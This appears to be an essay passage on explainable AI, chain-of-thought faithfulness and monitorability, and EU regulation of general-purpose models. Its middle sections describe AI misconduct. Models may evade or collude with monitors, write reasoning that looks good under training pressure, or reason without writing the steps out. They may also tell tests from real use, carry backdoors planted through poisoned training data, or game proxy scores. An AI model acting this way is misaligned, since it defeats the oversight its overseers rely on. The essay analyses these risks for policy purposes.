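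| Penalty during training | Disagreement with experts (SHAP GED) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 86.8% |
| Linear, for each detected element | 0.69 | 86.3% |
| Linear, for each image | 0.55 | 87.2% |
| Exponential, for each detected element | 1.16 | 88.6% |
| Exponential, for each image | 1.09 | 88.6% |

The best penalty cut disagreement with the experts by about 40% without reducing accuracy, but two of the four increased it. The measure is also open to doubt because it relies on SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers SHAP, and the researchers used SHAP both to train the network and to evaluate it. Agreement with experts also differs from faithfulness, because a faithful explanation should disagree with them if the network uses a cue they never considered.

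The two-stage design is more convincing than the measure. The second stage receives only a list of 14 elements, so a blurred background can't affect the predicted style unless it changes which elements the first stage detects. Anyone can delete the horseshoe arch from the list and run the second stage again. The design didn't reduce accuracy. Two versions of the network without any penalty reached 86.8% and 90.4%, against 84.9% for a standard image classifier. But the method needs experts whose judgement is worth copying. Art historians broadly agree on what makes a façade Gothic, but in hiring, the experts could be the same managers who underrated women.

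A counterfactual explanation describes a changed input for which the model gives a different output, for example "with one more year of experience, you would have got an interview." It reports what the model actually does, so it avoids the +0.5 problem. *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power* (Del Ser, Barredo-Arrieta and colleagues, 2022), which Díaz-Rodríguez co-wrote, describes a method for finding changes that are realistic and small but have a large effect on the output. These aims conflict, so the method gives the user a range of compromises. An image generator produces the candidates, such as altered versions of a man's face that a classifier labels as female. The five researchers tried the method on six tasks and report that it helped to expose bias and gaps in the data. They published *On generating trustworthy counterfactual explanations*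 with a sixth researcher in 2024.

A true counterfactual can still mislead by omission. The company could tell a rejected woman that another year of experience would have got her an interview, without mentioning that deleting "netball" would have too.

Díaz-Rodríguez's more recent work searches directly for unknown cues. *CUBIC* (Méndez, Bontempo and colleagues, 2025), on which she is the last author, studies classifiers built on CLIP, a network that places images and captions in the same mathematical space. A photograph of a bird and the word "bird" get similar coordinates, and the classifier draws a flat boundary through the space. CUBIC takes about 160,000 phrases from captions, adds each to a general label, for example turning "bird" into "bamboo forest, bird", and checks whether the coordinates shift towards one side of the boundary. Another language model filters out phrases that are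 legitimate evidence, and the remaining phrases with the strongest effect are treated as possible biases. The method does not require anyone to guess the bias in advance or find images on which the classifier fails.

The researchers tested this on classifiers with deliberately biased training data. On photographs of celebrities, CUBIC's first guess was right 21% of the time, against 4% for an earlier method, B2T. The right answer was among its first five guesses 37% of the time, against 14% for B2T. In a much smaller test on birds, B2T did slightly better on the first guess and CUBIC on the first five. This is good progress, but CUBIC still missed nearly two-thirds of the celebrity biases even with five guesses for each. It also depends on what CLIP can represent, which is a weakness in specialised fields such as medical imaging, where the hospital-label problem arose. CUBIC may be most useful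 for suggesting possible biases that an auditor can then test by changing the images.

Francisco Herrera answered critics of the field in a 2025 article, *Reflections and attentiveness on explainable artificial intelligence*, whose subtitle describes a journey "from criticisms to human-AI collaboration". If collaboration is the goal, explanations should be judged by whether people make better decisions with them than without them. Adebayo and colleagues ran a user study of this kind, with poor results. Herrera also addressed language models in *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (2025).

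### Written reasoning in language models

Many language models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. This text, known as a chain of thought, may not describe the computation that produced the answer, even though it seems to meet the audience-based definition because readers can follow it without a heatmap.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for signs of this in models' behaviour. A model might answer "yes" both when asked whether A is larger than B and when asked whether B is larger than A, and give plausible reasons each time. Something other than those reasons is then probably driving the answers. Models trained to reason at length did better than others on such tests, but they weren't entirely faithful.

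Other researchers alter a model's written reasoning and see whether its answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes tests that cut the reasoning short, insert mistakes or paraphrase it. If the answer stays the same, the written steps probably had little effect on it. This is the same logic as deleting "netball" and running the CV software again.

Safety may not require perfect faithfulness. Someone monitoring a model for dangerous behaviour only needs the text to reveal the danger, a property called monitorability. A model's reasoning can look faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out a key factor. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions, the last of which is that the monitor catches the harm. Even when the text reveals the danger, this last condition can fail because the monitor is weak or colludes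 with the model, or because the model evades it.

Researchers also worry that monitorability won't last. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) interviewed 25 experts for a report on how well today's oversight methods would work as models become more capable, and what could weaken them. AISI's May 2026 post, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, is based on that report.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less useful for monitoring. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds badly specified rewards to the known threats. Two of these are training a model under pressure from a monitor and accidentally letting the reasoning influence the model's grades, both of which can teach the model to write reasoning that looks good. Another is latent reasoning, in which a model works through a problem without writing out the steps, so a monitor would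 have little to read.

Outsiders often can't read a model's reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), in May 2026 OpenAI gave its customers summaries instead of the raw text, and several of Anthropic's models omitted the reasoning by default. An auditor who gets only a summary has to trust both the reasoning and the summary.

### Looking inside the model

Another option is to study the numbers inside a network directly, which avoids some of the objections above. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies only to complete and linear attributions, which most work on internals doesn't use. A researcher with access to the network can also test faithfulness directly by changing an internal signal and seeing whether the output changes.

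Explanations can still miss flaws that nobody suspects. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, concept scores, which come from a network's internal signals, revealed the hospital tag when the researchers included "tag" among the concepts. When they tested only genuine medical concepts, the flawed model's scores looked much like the normal one's. CUBIC, which also works with internal representations, replaces the short list with 160,000 phrases, but it can't find anything that those phrases and CLIP don't capture. An algorithm can also pick out recurring patterns in a network's activity without any list, but someone then has to work out what each pattern means, and that interpretation is itself an explanation that may be wrong.

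Studying a model's internals is therefore more useful for testing a suspicion than for showing that the model has no hidden flaws. It also requires much more access than most outside auditors have.

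## Regulating uses and preventing catastrophe

An auditor can check whether CV-screening software treats women fairly because its purpose is known. People who worry mainly about catastrophic risk, meaning mass death or a lasting loss of human control, want to examine a model before anyone has decided how to use it. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues instead defend the European approach as one that "regulates usages rather than models and technology themselves", and conclude that lawmakers should regulate products and their use but leave scientific progress alone.

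The main attraction of this position is that it keeps rules in proportion to the stakes. The HLEG's *Draft AI Ethics Guidelines* (2018) pointed out that a song recommender doesn't need the same rules as a system that recommends critical medical treatment. The 2023 review also gives philosophical reasons for focusing on the present. It recommends examining claims about human-level AI critically, discussing the most concrete and pressing problems, and asking whether AI is the most important problem when the world also faces climate change and poverty. It adds that language models work very differently from brains and make mistakes that people wouldn't. That is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot thinks like a person, but it is little evidence about whether the chatbot is dangerous, since a system unlike a brain can still be harmful.

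### The warnings of 2023

The review appeared during a public argument over AI development. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues read the letter as pointing out that regulation lags behind technical progress. They quote its request that researchers concentrate on making existing systems safer and more transparent, but don't discuss whether to pause. This makes the letter look closer to their own position than it was, because a pause restricts training models regardless of how they will be used.

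The review similarly treats an argument by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as an argument for regulation. Hinton argued that evolution gave people built-in goals, such as eating and avoiding injury, whereas AI has no innate goals, so the big question is whether its goals will benefit us. But he was describing a technical problem, and a law that requires good goals is of little use if nobody knows how to instil them.

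The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, then published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The review describes the controversy as being about how close humanity is to the point where AI could realistically threaten its existence, but doesn't give an answer.

It is more definite about three policy proposals from the same organisation, which its authors say promote AI safety:

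- Developers should be legally liable for harm. Exempting those who make general-purpose systems would shift the burden to smaller companies and users.
- Regulators should look beyond the application to the whole life of the product, including the data and design choices behind a model.
- People should oversee high-risk systems, as the EU was already planning to require.

The second proposal is hard to reconcile with regulating "usages rather than models", since developers make many of those choices before a model has any particular use. Elsewhere in the review, the six authors approvingly report the European Parliament's plans for special rules on general-purpose systems, and warn that without regulation the consequences "may be hard to revert". They were therefore more willing to regulate models than their slogan suggests.

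Their answer to the debate is that regulation is "a key for consensus", and they argue that it has helped societies agree on the benefits and limits of earlier technologies, including social networks. Social networks are an odd example, because people still disagree bitterly about them and much of the regulation arrived after the networks had billions of users. People who disagree about the risk of extinction could still agree on liability or human oversight, but that wouldn't settle whether a company may train a model that some of them think could kill everyone.

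### Alignment problems in the safety requirement

The review's short section on safety does list several unsolved problems from alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

One problem is value learning. A model can partly learn to tell pleasant situations from unpleasant ones, but the values it assigns to them come from its training and don't truly measure what people care about. A related problem is proxy gaming, where a system raises its score on a measurable stand-in without achieving the real aim. Suppose a company rewards its CV software for picking people who stay in the job a long time. The software might learn to prefer applicants with few other options, which would improve the score without finding better employees. According to the review, a good proxy isn't enough, because a model must also withstand attempts to manipulate it.

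Backdoors, which are on the review's own list, are a third problem. An attacker poisons the training data so that the model behaves normally except when the input contains a chosen trigger. The CV company could run thousands of tests without finding the trigger. If it had built its software on someone else's model, every other product built on that model might have the same backdoor, which is an argument for checking the model at its source.

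The review's scale of robustness has a similar limit, since level 4 covers only "all known risks". Level 5 adjusts the requirements to the system's context and use, so it could cover a new danger once someone had noticed it, but no level covers dangers that nobody has thought of. Nobody could prove robustness to those. Still, people who fear catastrophe often worry about such failures, and about having no second chance after one.

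A systematic review by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), *AI Safety for Everyone*, makes the overlap with alignment research less surprising. They found that safety research addresses a wide range of risks across the whole life of AI systems. They prefer to treat the field as part of technological safety in general, and reject the idea that it is mainly about existential risk from advanced AI. But they drew mainly on peer-reviewed literature, and they recommend that future reviews include more preprints, technical reports and online forums. A lot of work on catastrophic risk appears there, so their sample probably underrepresents it.

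### The same model under two kinds of check

Suppose the CV company builds its product on a general-purpose model that another firm has trained. The two approaches would lead to quite different checks:

| | Regulating uses | Preventing catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| What is assessed | The CV software, as employers use it | The underlying model, whatever people build with it |
| Which harm matters most | Unfair rejection and other harm to safety or rights | Mass death or lasting loss of human control |
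| When checks happen | Before sale and while the software is in use | During training, before release and afterwards |
| What counts as evidence | Selection rates, documentation, logs and incident reports | Tests for dangerous abilities, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and study of the model's internals |

Passing one kind of check is little evidence of passing the other. The software could select men and women fairly even if the model beneath it could help someone design a pathogen, and a model with no dangerous abilities could still mark down netball players.

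Regulating uses and preventing catastrophe differ most in the evidence available. Unfair rejections happen often, so a company can count them, change its software and count again. Nobody can estimate the risk of a catastrophe that way, so researchers must rely on indirect evidence, which is easier to dispute.

The use-based approach also needs a fairly short list of uses. The "operational design domain" that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues recommend is sensible for recruitment software, but for a general-purpose model it would either be too broad to test or exclude most of what customers buy the model to do.

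### Danger before a declared use

Critics of a purely use-based approach object that a model can be dangerous before it has any declared use. Someone could steal it, or its developer could use it internally. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies. People who want to use a model to make a pathogen also won't comply with a requirement to register high-risk uses.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes how several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Assessing the same models for use in recruitment or credit scoring wouldn't have covered this risk. The report also warns that models can increasingly tell tests from real use, so a good test result before release is weaker evidence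 of safety than it seems.

One reply is that present harms are documented and the law already covers many of them. The review gives the example of a chatbot that encourages someone to take their own life, which raises the question of who is responsible and must answer to the family. Courts and regulators can already handle such a case. Making a biological weapon is also a crime, whatever tools the criminal uses. But these laws work largely by punishing or compensating after harm occurs, and no company could compensate for millions of deaths.

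Long-range forecasts are also very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt rules that don't work, and governments that wait may be unprepared. But forecasts can also underestimate how fast AI will advance. In 2018 the HLEG wrote in a draft that all existing AI was domain-specific and that self-improving general AI seemed to belong to the "very distant future". Less than five years later, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues wrote about the "near general-purpose capabilities" of ChatGPT and GPT-4. General ability doesn't imply a loss of control, but a regulator who had relied on the draft would have had less time to prepare than expected.

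A defender of the European approach can correctly add that alignment research offers no guarantees either, and the review itself calls the field's main problems unsolved. This is a fair reply to anyone who presents alignment as a finished alternative to regulation, but it doesn't justify leaving models unregulated. If nobody can show that a very capable model is safe, one option is not to build it yet, as the pause letter proposed. The review's aim of leaving scientific progress alone seems to rule that out. But science and product are hard to separate in AI, because the trained model is both the result of the research and what the company sells.

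### How the HLEG dropped its red lines

The HLEG had argued over long-term risk well before 2023. Its December 2018 draft had a subsection on "potential longer-term concerns", which it called "highly controversial" among its own members. The examples were artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and AI that repeatedly improves itself without supervision. A footnote explained that a self-improving system would build a more powerful successor, which would build another, and that nothing would ensure that human values survived this process, even if the designers had carefully given them to the first system. The draft said the probability might be very low but the harm very high, and recommended research to reduce the uncertainty.

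In the final guidelines of April 2019, the section on long-term concerns became a short paragraph that recommended assessing them regularly. The examples moved to a footnote, which said that many people considered them unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta reported in *No red lines* that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi had threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who had helped write the section, conceded that the scenarios were very unlikely but thought it wrong to ignore them.

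The group also argued about "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. The law firm Freshfields reported in *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines* that a leaked earlier draft had used that term for its list of such uses, but the published draft called them "critical concerns". According to Klöver and Fanta, Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who worked for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining the red lines. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated facial identification, and AI that conceals that it is AI. Industry representatives then pushed to remove the term from the whole document. They were well placed to do so because 23 of the 52 members came from companies and three more from lobbying associations.

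In *AI at the service of society* (2019), his slides for a meeting at the European Parliament, Metzinger complained that no non-negotiable red lines were left. He also argued that some situations can have no ethically acceptable trade-off, whereas the final guidelines mostly advise developers to weigh trade-offs and document them. He accused industry of "ethics-washing", which he defined as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation.

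Industry pressure explains the loss of the red lines better than it explains the shrinking of the section on long-term risk. According to Klöver and Fanta, the two people who threatened to resign over that section were academics. AI ethics scholars still disagree about how much attention long-term risks deserve.

Metzinger was harsher in a newspaper article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only people can be trustworthy and that good, robust technology makes an unethical company or government more effective. The 2023 review partly answers this by saying that trustworthiness also concerns the people and processes around a system. But a conformity assessment mostly examines a product and its paperwork, so it would do little to stop a company with bad intentions.

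Even so, Metzinger called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who had worked with him on text that the group left out, shared his disappointment and his praise in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). Mark Coeckelbergh, later a co-author of the 2023 review, was another critic from inside the group. In 2020 he and Metzinger published *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* in Tagesspiegel Background, arguing that the Commission had ignored its own experts in its white paper on AI.

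The AI Act later gave some of the red lines legal force, including those on social scoring, several biometric uses and undisclosed chatbots. It does not cover military systems, including autonomous weapons.

### Rules for general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate regime for general-purpose models, but the final Act does. All providers of such models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. Some models pose "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Their providers must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the models from theft and attack, and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave.

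The law presumes that a model is powerful enough to belong in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, whatever the model is used for. This threshold is crude, because a smaller model can be more dangerous than a larger one. The Commission can therefore add models below the threshold, and providers can argue that their models above it don't belong.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts wrote for the Commission, followed in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Six years earlier, the HLEG had put its examples of long-term risk in a footnote.

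Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but the legal duties behind it are binding. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Signatories must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and proceed with a model only if its risk stays within that limit. A developer therefore largely sets its own standard, as the CV company does, although the Code often requires outside evaluators and the Commission's AI Office sees the reports.

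The duties began to apply in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models on the market before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so it is too early to judge how firmly it will use them.

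The EU has moved well beyond regulating only uses. It now assesses models, names catastrophic harms and asks for evidence about what a model can do. It has changed least in when its rules apply. The Code covers development as well as release, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A laboratory that kept its most capable model for its own research might therefore have no duties under these rules, even if the model was dangerous and could be stolen.
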